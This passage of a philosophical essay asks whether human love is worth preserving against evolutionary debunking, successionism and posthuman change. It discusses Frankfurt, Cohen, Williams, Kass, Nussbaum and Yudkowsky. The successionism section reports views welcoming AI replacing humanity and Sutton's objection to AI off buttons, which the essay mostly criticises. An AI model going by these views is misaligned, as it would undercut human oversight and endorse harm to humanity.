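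It does, however, undercut one of Pearce's two arguments. He maintains that his programme is rational even by people's existing aims, because it efficiently delivers the happiness they already seek. He concedes that people do not always seek happiness. The mother is an exception. She does not want her son to be healthy for the sake of her own mood, so a drug that improved her mood would not give her what she wanted. That leaves Pearce's other argument, the ethical claim that only experience has value, which anyone who shares Moore's reaction to a world of pleasure alone will reject.

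His case is much stronger for the suffering that love involves. Much of the dread parents feel does nothing to help their children. If the mother could watch for her son's fevers just as closely while suffering less, it is hard to see what either of them would lose.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Evolutionary debunkers worry that natural selection made people believe love is good, and would have done so whether or not it was true. The philosopher Sharon Street gave this worry its best-known form in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them.

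Street starts from the claim that natural selection has hugely influenced what people value. Ancestors who took a child's hunger as a reason to feed it left more descendants than those who were indifferent. A different history would have produced different convictions. Darwin remarked in *The Descent of Man* that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Street then asks realists how this influence relates to the independent truths about value they believe in. They can say that it is unrelated or that it is related, and she argues that both answers lead to trouble.

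If natural selection shaped human values without any relation to the truth about value, people could have arrived at true values only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the boat's course. Careful reflection does not help much, because people test each evaluative judgment against their others, which selection has also shaped.

If there is a relation, the obvious suggestion is that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp truths about value, much as it favoured those who could see predators. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. Ancestors who judged that their children's needs mattered fed their children, and fed children tended to survive. This fully explains the judgment, whether or not it was true. Beliefs about predators are different, because we can't explain why it was useful to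 believe that a lion was near without mentioning lions. The first hypothesis also leaves it unclear why grasping truths about value would have helped anyone to reproduce, or why those truths would happen to favour kin and those who return favours.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that love is worthless. Someone who learns that a clock reading noon has stopped loses a reason to believe that it is noon, but gains no reason to believe that it isn't. Similarly, a realist who accepted Street's argument would have to say that nobody knows whether love is good. Street instead gives up realism and holds that value depends on the attitudes of creatures who value things. On her view, if the adoptive mother's attachment to her son fits with the rest of what she values, and she would endorse it after thinking it through, then her love has real worth for her, and natural selection's part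 in producing it does not undermine that worth.

In 2010 the realist David Enoch replied that truths about value and human attitudes might be correlated without either influencing the other. His argument assumes only that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushes creatures to value what helps them survive, so it pushes them, roughly, towards valuing what is good. The obvious objection is that this assumes an evaluative truth to defend our knowledge of evaluative truths. Enoch's defenders answer that nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without relying on the senses at some point. That seems right, but clever hive bees could defend killing their brothers in the same way, by assuming that the growth of the colony is good. The reply shows that realism is consistent with evolution, but does little to show that human values are the correct ones.

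Another reply is that people can reach truths by reasoning even if knowing those truths did not help their ancestors survive. Advanced mathematics is an example, and Derek Parfit thought that some moral knowledge is similar. In 2012, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer used this idea to defend the principle that everyone's good counts equally. They argued that natural selection does not explain this principle, since acting on it means giving resources to strangers. Selection does readily explain why people favour their own kin, so they discounted the intuitions that support partiality.

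This version of debunking bears most directly on love, because a mother's love is partial to her own child. But it challenges the belief that she has a special reason to put that child first. Someone who gives up that belief can still think love extremely valuable, for instance because children do badly without it.

Selective debunking is also hard to limit to its intended targets, as Guy Kahane argued in 2011. The principle that everyone's good counts equally gives no guidance until someone says what a person's good consists of. If the answer is pleasure and the absence of pain, selection explains that conviction at least as easily as it explains love for one's children, because creatures that enjoyed being burned would have been less likely to survive. Street makes the same point about pain. Selection can also explain why we value knowledge, since ancestors who were curious enough to explore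 sometimes found water. A hedonist therefore cannot use evolution to deny that love is a final good while still counting pleasure as one. Some reply that introspection reveals the goodness of pleasure directly. Perhaps it does, but many parents would report something just as immediate about their children.

### Siding with the process

In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, Hanson begins by observing that most people take on the values of their local culture and mix these with a personality that comes from their genes. A long process of genetic and cultural selection shaped all these sources of a person's values. This challenges anyone who wants to keep love because it feels precious to explain why they side with that feeling, which is one product of the process, rather than with the process itself.

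The challenge has some force, because people sometimes overrule a feeling by considering what it is for. Someone terrified of harmless spiders may reason that fear exists to keep people safe, that these spiders pose no danger, and so that the fear is worth getting rid of. By the same reasoning, love would be worth getting rid of once it no longer helped anyone leave descendants.

But the person with the phobia is appealing to her own concern for safety and comfort, which here matches the evolved function of fear. When the two conflict, people follow their own concerns. A couple who use contraception keep sexual desire from serving its evolved function, and learning some biology does not make them think they have made a mistake.

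It is also unclear what siding with the process would mean, since selection has results but no aims. A person would have to pick one of its results, such as a large number of descendants, and adopt it as a goal, and she could only make this choice using the attitudes she already has. Nor is it clear why she should side with selection rather than with the chemistry it arose from, or the physics that gave rise to the chemistry. A man who discovers that his parents had him only to secure an inheritance has learned why he exists, but this doesn't give him a duty to care about the inheritance.

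For anyone who did side with selection, love would be replaceable, worth keeping for exactly as long as it helped a lineage to continue. Hanson's forecast that minds which ignore reproduction will dwindle is a separate matter. It may be correct, and it would give people who value love a practical reason to attend to selection, as a sailor attends to the weather.

### Successionism

Successionism is the view that it could be good for greater minds to replace humanity. A successionist might see human emotions as early tools that later minds could rightly discard. The view has followers in the technology industry. Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for objecting to a takeover by digital minds, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Vox's reporter attended an invitation-only symposium on the subject in New York in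 September 2025, where the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Those attending did not necessarily hold the view, and one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, came to argue that AI should remain a tool. But a researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that it would be all right if no humans survived, since AI systems learn from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

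Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised the symposium. His podcast, The Trajectory, has a series called Worthy Successor about which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future. At the symposium he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that currently carries it. He asked whether people shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further, and have blissful experiences and forms of value that no human can dream of. He objected to tying "all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes".

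Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, warns that the label is too narrow because many people in the same circles reject replacement by AI but still want posthumans to take over from the biological species, as long as they themselves become those posthumans. The difference matters for love because an upload would presumably start out with it, while an AI system of a new design might never have it.

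The philosopher Eric Dietrich gives the most explicit argument for human extinction in *Homo sapiens 2.0*. He holds that people have a duty to become more moral, and that they do so by realising that others matter as they themselves do. He calls this step the Copernican turn, and he thinks evolution limits how far humans can take it. Preferences for kin, one's own group and mating helped our ancestors reproduce, and he blames these preferences for child abuse, racism and rape. He argues that machines without this history could complete the turn at once. Humans took many thousands of years to work out that slavery is wrong, but such machines would know it as soon as they considered the idea. He concludes that people should build these machines and then bring about their own extinction.

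Dietrich sees some worth in human emotion. His machines must have sympathy, which he regards as the central ingredient of morality, and he wants them to preserve what is good in humanity, including art and science. But he would leave partiality behind, and he counts a mother's preference for her own child among the harmful preferences.

His evidence for this is weaker than he makes it sound. He reports that having a stepfather is the best predictor of whether a child will suffer abuse. Even if that is true, abuse could be far more common among stepfathers than among biological fathers while most men in both groups do no harm. Studies have also found that adoptive parents invest about as much in their children as biological parents do, which suggests that human attachment depends much less on shared genes than his argument requires. His evolutionary explanation of rape is also heavily disputed.

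He also says too little about how the machines would come to care. Humans are conscious machines, he argues, so a machine with human-level intelligence would almost certainly be conscious too. But the human case shows only that one kind of machine is conscious, not which of its features make it so. He then says that the Copernican turn produces sympathy, although he said earlier that making the turn requires sympathy. His account would therefore be of little help to a designer who did not already know how to build sympathy.

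Even if the machines turned out as Dietrich hopes, it would not follow that humans should cease to exist. He says that human existence would then be at best pointless and at worst detrimental. But such good and capable machines could presumably prevent most of the harm people do without getting rid of them. And a life does not become pointless because better lives are possible, just as the mother does not want to replace her son even though she has surely met kinder and cleverer boys.

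Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, thinks it is inevitable that either AI or augmented humans will succeed us. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons: no single authority governs humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. The fourth reason is the weakest, because the cleverest people are rarely the most powerful, though it might hold if the gap in ability were large enough.

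Sutton encourages people to feel positive about this. He described a transition from replicators, such as plants and people, which make copies of themselves without understanding how they work, to an age of design, when intelligent things deliberately design others. He ranks the age of design as the fourth great stage of the universe, after dust, stars and planets with life. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, Sutton calls AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development and concludes that people should welcome it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". That conclusion does not follow from inevitability, since ageing has so far been inevitable and people have had good reason to resist it. Sutton accepted in the interview that some possible successions would be bad.

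Sutton often compares AI systems to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which relays an essay from the *Wall Street Journal*, quotes him asking whether a parent would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing, and saying that he saw nothing sacred in human DNA. The adoptive mother could agree about the DNA, since she and her son share no recent ancestry. But Patel pointed out that parents do try to give their children good values, and that being related to the next generation is no comfort if it turns out to be cruel. Sutton replied by asking whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on.

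If there is no universal standard, that counts against successionism too, because nobody can then say that the new minds are better in a way that obliges humans to make room for them. Sutton does not claim such an obligation. He wants change to be voluntary, and he thinks people should attend to their own goals and families and be less eager to dictate how the universe develops. On his view, the mother may love her son as much as she likes, but he questions her right to insist that minds in the distant future love in the same way. Questioning that right does not imply that her love is worthless or that something else could take its place.

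Jan Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that successionism appeals to people who build AI and also fear its consequences. They are under psychological strain, and a story that makes them heroes on the right side of history relieves it. This may well be accurate, but as an objection to successionism it has the same weakness as the tool argument against love, because explaining why people hold a view does not settle whether the view is right.

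Vox answers more directly that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This gives people a reason not to step aside, but it cannot show that the lives of conscious AI systems would be worth less, since those systems would be valuable to themselves too. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, take a position between the two camps. They hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that people should protect it from extinction. If extinction threatened anyway, they think it might be useful to envisage a successor that could preserve and pass on this value. People could welcome such a successor as an heir without thinking that anything human had become obsolete.

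If a "greater" mind is one with more intelligence or power, then an immense intellect that cares for nobody would count as greater, and it is hard to see why anyone should make way for it. If greatness includes moral worth, as it does for Dietrich, then someone has to say which things are good, and love is an obvious candidate. Faggella could answer that the new minds will have goods that humans cannot imagine, and he may be right. But nobody can yet weigh an unimaginable good against a familiar one, and minds with so much more capacity than ours might well have both.

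## The view that love is an evolutionary accident worth keeping

Yudkowsky accepts the evolutionary debunkers' account of how love arose, but he still thinks love is precious and that people should pass it on. These beliefs conflict only if a thing's origin determines its worth. The philosopher Peter Lipton made this point in Lipton and Soble (2005), a pair of online answers to a parent's question. He wrote that natural selection may explain why parents care most about their own children, but that this doesn't make their love any less real. The explanation does imply that parents don't choose to love their children so much, but few people thought they did.

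### One criterion, many desires

Natural selection favors genes only for leaving more copies than their rivals. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asks why it did not produce creatures whose only desire was to spread their genes. Such a creature would have sex only to conceive and would give up sweets as soon as they harmed its chances of reproducing. It would not need curiosity, because it could explore simply from knowing that exploration tends to help spread its genes. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she used more of the family's resources than she contributed, and would then kill herself.

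Tooby and Cosmides doubt that anyone could build a device that always finds the action that most increases fitness. Yudkowsky thinks a cruder version is possible in principle, with a desire to reproduce and inborn knowledge about what usually helps. It would be hard to evolve, though, because natural selection cannot redesign a brain all at once.

An animal that eats sweet fruit in autumn stores fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. Early brains could not follow that chain of events, but they could register that an apple tasted good and learn where to find more. Selection, whose single criterion was reproduction, therefore built up many separate rewards, for food, sex, nests, helping siblings and much else. Yudkowsky describes the criterion as having "splintered into a thousand shards of desire". Each reward was closely tied to what the animal did but only loosely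 to reproduction. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already wanted, because adding planning to the old rewards took far less rebuilding than replacing them all with one goal.

This history helps explain why people want these things for their own sake and not as steps towards reproduction. But it covers only what people value and leaves open whether they are right to value it.

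### Judging love by evolved standards

Most people who learn about inclusive fitness, the biologist's measure of how well an organism spreads its genes, don't want to devote their lives to it because it sounds dull. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection also produced the tastes for novelty, elegance and challenge that make it sound dull. He responds "So what?" because he doesn't think their origin counts against them.

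He defends that response in *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*, a dialogue on Read the Sequences. One speaker marvels that evolution, which lets elephants starve when their teeth wear out, could have produced anything as fine as love. The other replies that evolution also shaped us to admire love. Creatures that evolved to prize something else would have marvelled at that instead, so there is no coincidence to explain.

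This reasoning is circular, which would defeat it if Yudkowsky were using human approval as evidence that love is good independently of anyone's attitudes, but he isn't. He thinks no argument could move a mind that cared about nothing, because every argument for love appeals to something the listener already values. Adding a designer behind evolution would not help either, since the designer's preference for love would have to come from somewhere. The first love had to come from something that did not love, just as the first living thing came from matter that was not alive.

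The circularity is harmless for another reason. Someone who rejects love because an unthinking process produced it must be judging by some standard, and that standard has a history too. She can't reject love for its accidental history without also disqualifying her own standard.

Darwin's hive bees, who would think it their duty to kill their brothers, could reason in the same way, and Yudkowsky would have to admit that no argument is guaranteed to change their minds. A realist about value will find this unsatisfying. But people who judge their values by their other values won't endorse all of them. An addict may crave a drug and wish he didn't, because the craving conflicts with the other things he cares about. Most people who examine their love for their children find no such conflict, which is some support for keeping it, though only by standards they already have.

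Even if love began as an evolutionary accident, later minds could be created to love on purpose. Yudkowsky's dialogue ends with children of the far future asking how they came to love. Their parents answer that people who loved created them to love, and that the same was true of earlier generations, back to "lovers created by something that did not love".

### Wanting strange futures

Wanting descendants to love as humans do may seem parochial, since they could have joys of their own that no human would recognise. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, says he would count it as a win if strange minds filled the universe and had fun in ways he struggled to understand. But he argues that wanting other minds to have fun in their own way is a human value too, and that it will shape the future only if the minds in charge share it.

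He distinguishes liking vanilla ice cream from wanting everyone, aliens included, to have whatever ice cream they enjoy. The future would be much worse without the second desire, but it can do without the first. In one of his parables, travellers from Earth meet the drones of an alien ant queen, who say they would gladly kill the humans for their resources. The humans ask whether sentient beings naturally care about one another, and the drones reply that this is just something humans do.

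In another parable, an AI fills galaxies with puppet shows. No two are alike, and they are complex by any technical measure, but nobody watches them and the puppets feel nothing. People who say they want the future to be rich and varied usually assume that someone will be enjoying it. Faggella's hope for blissful experiences beyond human imagination is a similar wish. A successor would produce such experiences only if it shared that hope or at least had a use for them.

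*Losing the Future*, part of the book's online supplement, generalises the point by arguing that the main reason to expect some feature of minds to exist in the distant future is that something wants it there. The chess computer Deep Blue played very well without pleasure or pain, and the supplement's best guess is that superintelligent machines could likewise do without consciousness. It also guesses that the chance of such a machine caring about consciousness is well below 50%, and that the chance of it caring about happy experiences is lower still.

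On this view, our descendants in a good future might have very different bodies, perhaps with five eyes instead of two, but they should care about one another, and their happiness should be tied to the events of their lives. Galaxies packed with the smallest brains that can feel pleasure would be a tragedy by comparison. Yudkowsky develops this worry in *Value is Fragile*.

A trait can survive because it is useful, even if nobody wants to keep it. Hanson, for example, expects some attachment to last among allies for as long as it works. Anyone who wants love to outlast its usefulness needs successors who value it.

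### Frankfurt on love and its reasons

Harry Frankfurt reached a similar view of love without relying on evolution. In a much-discussed example, a man can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. Bernard Williams thought that a husband who looked for a general principle permitting him to save her would have had "one thought too many". Frankfurt (2009), in *The Reasons of Love*, agrees but says that the man's reason comes from loving her rather than from being married to her, since she might have tried several times to murder him, or the two might barely know each other. If he loves her, her danger is already a reason to save her, because to love someone is partly to treat their interests as reasons for acting.

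Frankfurt also says that his children are precious to him because he loves them, which reverses the usual account that people come to love something because they notice its value. He says that he loved his children before they were born, when he knew nothing of their merits, and that he loves them more than other children, but not because he thinks they are better. He adds that natural selection presumably explains why parents love their children this way.

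If love does not begin as a judgement about how good the child is, natural selection had no judgement to distort. The woman who adopted a boy need not believe he is objectively more important than the boy next door. She can accept that hormones and feeding him every day made her love him, and still have a reason to get up at night when he has a fever.

Frankfurt also distinguishes love from charity. Someone who wants to help the sick can choose any sick person, but no substitute, however similar, can replace a person one loves. *Frankfurt and Romantic Love* raises a problem for this view. A perfect duplicate would share every quality that can be described, so a lover who still preferred the original could give no reason except that the original is who she is. Many parents would accept that answer, but it would be harder to apply if people could be uploaded, because a mother might face two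 copies of her son with equal claims to be the boy she raised.

A second difficulty, which matters more for the distant future, is that if love creates its own reasons, a mind that never loved would have no such reasons and might feel no lack. Frankfurt explains why the mother should go on caring for her son, but not why people in a thousand years should care for anybody. He allows that people can love traditions and ideals as well as individuals, so someone who loves the human practice of loving has a reason to see that it continues. But he gives no argument to someone who is indifferent to it.

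### The experience machine

Frankfurt holds that love is at heart a practical concern for what is good for the beloved, rather than a feeling or a belief. Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is a good test of this view. In it, scientists float a customer in a tank with electrodes on her brain. She chooses a programme of experiences in advance, and once inside she believes that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people would have reason to refuse, because they want to do certain things and be a certain sort of person, and the machine gives only the impression of both.

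A mother who would refuse a pill that made her feel her son was thriving has the same reason to refuse forty happy years with a simulation of him in the machine. She would have every feeling that goes with love while her real son grew up without her.

Philosophers usually use the machine to argue against hedonism, but that argument is weaker than it looks. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they already lived in such a machine. About half of those told nothing about their real lives chose to stay, as did about half of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. People who refuse to enter may therefore be doing so more because they prefer the life they know than because they prefer reality. This weakens Nozick's case about which life is best, but not the point about what the mother wants. A future full of loving feelings directed at nobody real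 would not give people like her what they hoped to preserve.

### Cohen on keeping what exists

Faggella could still say that posthuman goods will be better than love. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought this would not be enough to justify the exchange. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them.

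Cohen's two main grounds are that people may value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its special relation to them. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the first with Michelangelo's *David*. Cohen would have wanted Michelangelo to leave the statue alone even if he could have broken it up and used the material for a better one. They illustrate the second with a bride who would not trade her wedding dress for a finer one. Cohen applied both grounds to human beings, because they are valuable creatures and because we are human ourselves.

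His view suits people who think love is an accident, because it doesn't require human nature to be special. Human nature has a claim to be conserved because it exists. Pugh and his co-authors observe that if humans had evolved differently, that other nature would have been the one to conserve.

Cohen thought that a large enough gain can outweigh the bias, and that justice always does. Pugh and his co-authors add that people not yet born have no existing nature to conserve, unless humanity as a whole counts as an existing thing. The argument therefore gives more reason to preserve an existing mother's love than to preserve love in the year 3000.

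The bias may also have a simpler explanation. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that someone who wants to maximise value can accept many of Cohen's examples by counting an object's history as part of its value, as Kagan did with Lincoln's pen. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, attributes the bias to the pain of severing attachments. That pain would be a good reason not to take love from people who have it, but a much weaker one if attachment faded over many generations and nobody alive felt the loss.

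### Loyalty to one's own kind

Critics may see all this as favouritism towards one's own group. Bernard Williams came close to accepting that description in his essay *The Human Prejudice*, which *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) explains and defends. Williams thought that humans matter more than other creatures to us, but not from the point of view of the universe, because he thought there was no such point of view. Critics ask which feature of humans justifies this, and suggest that rationality or sentience should count instead of species. Williams replied that people value those features from the same human standpoint, and that nobody can show that anything outside it supports their judgement.

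Williams imagined aliens who are wiser and better than humans. They conclude that the world would improve if they painlessly removed human prejudices and some peculiarities of human culture, or perhaps humans altogether. Williams thought people could justify resisting them by appealing to loyalty to their species, much as a small culture resists assimilation by a large one. He doubted that philosophers committed to impartial criteria could resist without relying on the same loyalty.

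Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist, objects that racists could defend themselves in the same terms. Williams had noted that when racists offer reasons, they tend to make false claims about intelligence or character, while people who favour humans usually treat "it's a human being" as reason enough. But he conceded that this difference did not prove that favouring humans is free of prejudice, and it seems a weak defence. A racist who dropped the false claims and simply said "he's one of us" would be no better. *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of teaching notes on the essay, raises the right question of what separates acceptable loyalties from unacceptable ones.

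Savulescu imagines discovering that half the people alive have bodies based on silicon instead of carbon. Most of their friends and neighbours would not much care, so he concludes that species is morally irrelevant. Grau replies that the silicon people would still be human in the everyday sense, which depends on how people respond to one another and not on biochemistry. If so, an upload who kept her friendships might be human in the sense that matters to Williams, and loyalty to humanity would be largely loyalty to a shared way of life.

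The charge applies less to Yudkowsky and Soares, who care little what species their successors belong to. They favour minds that love over minds that don't, but this need not wrong anybody. Racism injures people who already exist, whereas deciding which kinds of mind to create is more like deciding how to bring up a child, and parents cannot avoid acting on some view of what is worth passing on. The charge would be fair if Yudkowsky and Soares went on to mistreat conscious beings who lacked love, but Soares wants alien minds to have their own satisfactions, which rules that out.

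### Jealousy and tribal hatred

Natural selection also produced jealousy and tribal hatred, as Yudkowsky admits. He argues that love's origin doesn't count against it, so he cannot condemn hatred for its origin. One reader of *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow* said its reasoning would equally justify passing on religious worship, and another said the same of every inbuilt bias. A third answered that people should pass on only the parts of their psychology that they really want to keep, but that requires some way of choosing them.

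Yudkowsky judges each part of human nature by the rest of it. In his 2008 essay *Rebelling Within Nature*, he argues that people who rebel against their own nature are still acting in accordance with it. In discussion with readers, he denied that some drives have authority over others, saying that the whole mind judges each part and every part carries some weight. For example, a man's jealousy may favour secretly reading his wife's messages, but his love for her counts against it because it frightens her, and so does his sense of fairness. Nothing else in him opposes his love for her as strongly.

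The problem is that the verdict depends on what else is in the mind. If neighbours admire a jealous husband, his pride will support his jealousy. For someone raised in a blood feud, grief, loyalty and a sense of justice may all favour hating the other family. A reader raised this problem early on, saying that Yudkowsky had left himself no grounds for ranking harm and fairness above loyalty, authority or purity. Yudkowsky can appeal to what people would think if they knew more. This helps a good deal, since hatred often depends on false beliefs about the enemy, but it won't remove hatred based on accurate memories.

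Frankfurt offers a more precise test for jealousy by distinguishing love from infatuation, obsession and possessiveness. He treats parents' love for small children as the purest form of love. A husband who spies on his wife fails the test because he is acting out of fear, not for her good. Hatred of outsiders is harder to exclude, because a parent's real concern for a child can lead the parent to hate anyone who threatens that child. We also can't learn from a definition whether human brains could keep the concern and lose the possessiveness.

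Cohen said he would not want genetic engineers to eliminate all bad traits, envy included, partly because they belong to the package that makes humans the creatures we cherish. Pugh and colleagues describe a husband, Charles, whose pathological envy is straining his marriage. Anger management classes and psychotherapy have failed, so he takes a drug that reduces envy. This seems reasonable even by Cohen's standards, because Charles gives up a trait of his own to save something he values more. It is also a much smaller step than abolishing envy in the whole species.

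Cohen also thought that a thing could change a great deal and remain what it is. His example was All Souls College in Oxford. Pugh and his co-authors point out that adding plumbing and electricity did not spoil the college, but that a glass tower in the main quad would. To apply this to love, people would need to agree on which parts of it can change without spoiling it. Couples disagree about exclusiveness, for example, which some regard as essential to their love and others as a leftover from an age of uncertain paternity.

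A husband who reads his wife's messages fails all these standards, but the standards do not settle how far a parent may favour her own child, or whether love should still hurt when it ends. The order in which people make changes may also matter, because each change to their minds affects how they judge the next. A couple might remove jealousy, then see no point in missing each other when apart and remove that too, and then find that neither would mind if the other left. They would have approved of every step when they took it. To guard against this, they could ask before the first change whether they would accept the final result, provided they could foresee it.

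## The view that love needs a human body and human limits

Some philosophers think people could lose love by giving up their bodies, becoming immortal, or moving beyond the normal range of human ability, even if they never edited their feelings.

The claim that love needs a human body and human limits can mean that love would be impossible without them. It can also mean only that love would be different. For example, love between people who never aged might involve less fear and hurry. Or it can mean that love would matter less, because less in anyone's life would depend on it. Writers who suggest that love would be impossible often give good reasons only to think it would be different.

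### Feelings and the body

In 1884 the psychologist William James argued that an emotion is the feeling of changes in the body as they happen. In his account, the sight of a bear directly sets off trembling and a racing heart, and fear is the feeling of these changes. Most people think the reverse, that fear comes first and causes the trembling. The Danish physician Carl Lange published a similar theory the next year. James asked readers to imagine a strong emotion and then subtract every bodily sensation from it, such as the pounding heart and the shallow breath. He thought that no fear would remain, only a cold judgement that the bear was dangerous.

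If love consists partly of such feelings, it seems a mind without a body could not love. Lunceford (2018) draws a similar conclusion about AI in *Love, Emotion and the Singularity*. Love involves hormones as well as the brain, and early in a romance each partner's hormones influence the other's. Lunceford infers that a purely digital machine could only imitate love, and that a machine with human emotional abilities would have to be partly organic. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had written that machines can pool their memories, become one and separate again, and that humans call this falling in love, but Lunceford replies that it sounds more like working for a corporation.

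That is a fair reply to Kurzweil, but the hormones show only how human bodies produce love. Other bodies might produce it differently, just as aircraft fly without feathers. Lunceford also cites two researchers who warn that oxytocin is only one part of a complex system, not the molecular equivalent of love. If love depends on how the whole system works, other parts might serve the same function.

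Engineers could also give an upload a simulated body, with a heart, gut and glands that send its simulated brain the signals James's theory requires. The brain might not need all of those signals. The neurologist Antonio Damasio, who revived James's idea in *Descartes' Error* (1994), proposed that the brain has an "as-if" loop, in which the regions that map the body can enter the state they would be in if the heart were racing, even while it beats normally. If he is right, some feelings need only a map of the body, and a faithful upload would have a copy of that map.

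A critic can reply that a simulated heartbeat may not make anyone afraid, just as a simulated storm does not make anyone wet. An essay in The New Atlantis says posthumanism assumes that bodies and computer simulations are not essentially different, and this could be false. But if it is false because simulations feel nothing, uploads would lack pain and the taste of chocolate as well as love. The objection would then apply to consciousness in general and give no reason to think that love especially needs a body.

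Other philosophers reject James's starting point and hold that an emotion is an appraisal, a judgement about how things stand with something one cares about. In *Upheavals of Thought*, Nussbaum (2001) defends a theory of this kind, on which emotions are full of intelligence and are not mere animal impulses. Someone who grieves for her mother judges that a person very important to her own life has gone for good. Her throat may or may not tighten, and her grief may last for months while such sensations come and go. On this theory, a mind without a body could fear for a feverish boy if it saw the fever as a threat to someone it could not replace.

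James could object that an insurance company judges the risk to a child's health very accurately and feels no fear. Nussbaum would reply that the child's illness threatens nothing the company holds dear, and that for someone who does hold the child dear, fully accepting the judgement is itself being upset. It isn't obvious that a mind could be upset without anything like bodily agitation. But love is not mainly a series of agitations, since the adoptive mother loves her son even while she is asleep or doing her accounts. If Frankfurt is right that love is fundamentally a practical concern for someone's good, James's theory covers only the surges of feeling that accompany it.

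The argument from the body therefore applies to uploads without a simulated body and to successors that never had a body. It doesn't apply to longer lives, and it applies to drugs and gene editing only where they dull the body's reactions. It makes a good case that love would feel different for these uploads and successors. It doesn't show that love would be impossible for them, because the facts about hormones don't rule out an artificial body that could serve instead.

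### Kass on mortality

The physician and bioethicist Leon Kass praises mortality in *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, an essay in First Things based on a lecture he gave in Jerusalem in 2000. He argues that the natural limit to a full life, though not early death, is good for each of us because the limit keeps us interested, makes us serious, sharpens our sense of beauty and allows us to give our lives for something noble. He doubts that professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25% more tennis, or that parents whose last child has left for college would want another ten years of raising a family.

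Kass says surprisingly little about love itself. He suggests that people love beautiful things more when they recognise that neither they nor the things will last, and then asks, "How deeply could one deathless 'human' being love another?" He evidently thinks the answer is "not very deeply". His evidence comes mostly from Homer. Homer's immortal gods are frivolous and soon lose interest, while Odysseus turns down the goddess Calypso's offer of immortality to go home to his wife, Penelope.

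But Calypso's offer is a poor test, because Odysseus would have had to give up Penelope to accept it. His refusal shows that he preferred a mortal life at home to an endless one without her, but not what he would have said if Calypso had offered to make both him and Penelope immortal. The remark about parents is also weak evidence about love, since parents who are glad to have finished raising a child usually go on loving that child.

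The bioethicist Daniel Callahan doubted that awareness of death makes people take life more seriously. Bioethics Today's *Living Forever as Leon Kass* quotes him saying, at 75, that this had not been his experience. He still expected to die, so his experience is weak evidence about people who don't. Small children are a better counterexample, because a two-year-old clings to his mother without knowing that either of them will die. At least one strong form of love therefore does not depend on knowing about death.

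Kass makes an exception for the best friendships, which he thinks could grow indefinitely, especially when friends learn together. He wonders whether even friendship depends on a sense of shared fate, but he does not withdraw the exception. A marriage between two such friends could presumably grow in the same way.

He is more persuasive about children. He argues that the wish to stay young forever is hostile to them in principle, because they will take our place. Post (2009), in *Humanism, posthumanism, and compassionate love*, reports a similar worry from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who asked whether people should tamper with the balance between death and procreation. Arithmetic supports their worry. In a population of constant size, more than a fifth of people would be under 18 if everyone lived to 80, but fewer than 2% would be if everyone lived to 1,000. Parents might love their children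 as much as ever, but love for a young child would take up a far smaller part of human life.

Post sides with Kass and argues that human dignity lies in a capacity for generous love that people already have, including worry over a wayward child "who is not necessarily our own". He thinks no technology can supply this capacity. He may be right, but technology would not necessarily take it away. An adoptive mother who took a pill against ageing could still worry about her son.

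### Nussbaum on need

Martha Nussbaum makes a more careful argument in "Transcending Humanity", an essay in her book *Love's Knowledge* (1990). She too begins with Odysseus and Calypso. In her view, human limits give human excellence its point. A race is worth winning because bodies tire, and a god who could reach the finish at will would have nothing to win. She sees good reason to struggle against disease and early death, but she objects to the wish to exchange human life for a different kind of existence, because the goods people hope to take with them might not exist there.

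Her book *The Therapy of Desire* (1994) applies this reasoning to mortality. Generosity and justice involve sharing things people need to live, such as food. Parents matter to children partly because children would die without them. If nobody could die, these needs would disappear, and human relationships would take on the "optional, playful character" that Homer gives to the relationships of the gods. Removing mortality would bring "the death of value as we know it".

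The philosopher John Martin Fischer quotes these passages and answers them in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire* (1999). He points out that death is only one of the things people have to fear. An immortal could show courage in the face of pain, disfigurement or separation from loved ones. Children who could not die could still suffer physical and psychological damage if their parents neglected them. A marriage would still be worth working at, since the pain of a failed one might last indefinitely. Fischer does not consider the matter settled, but he thinks these goods would remain recognisably like ours.

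Nussbaum had nearly granted this earlier. In *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986), she wrote that courage requires "the risk of death or of serious damage" (quoted in First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life*). On that wording, an immortal who could be seriously damaged could be brave.

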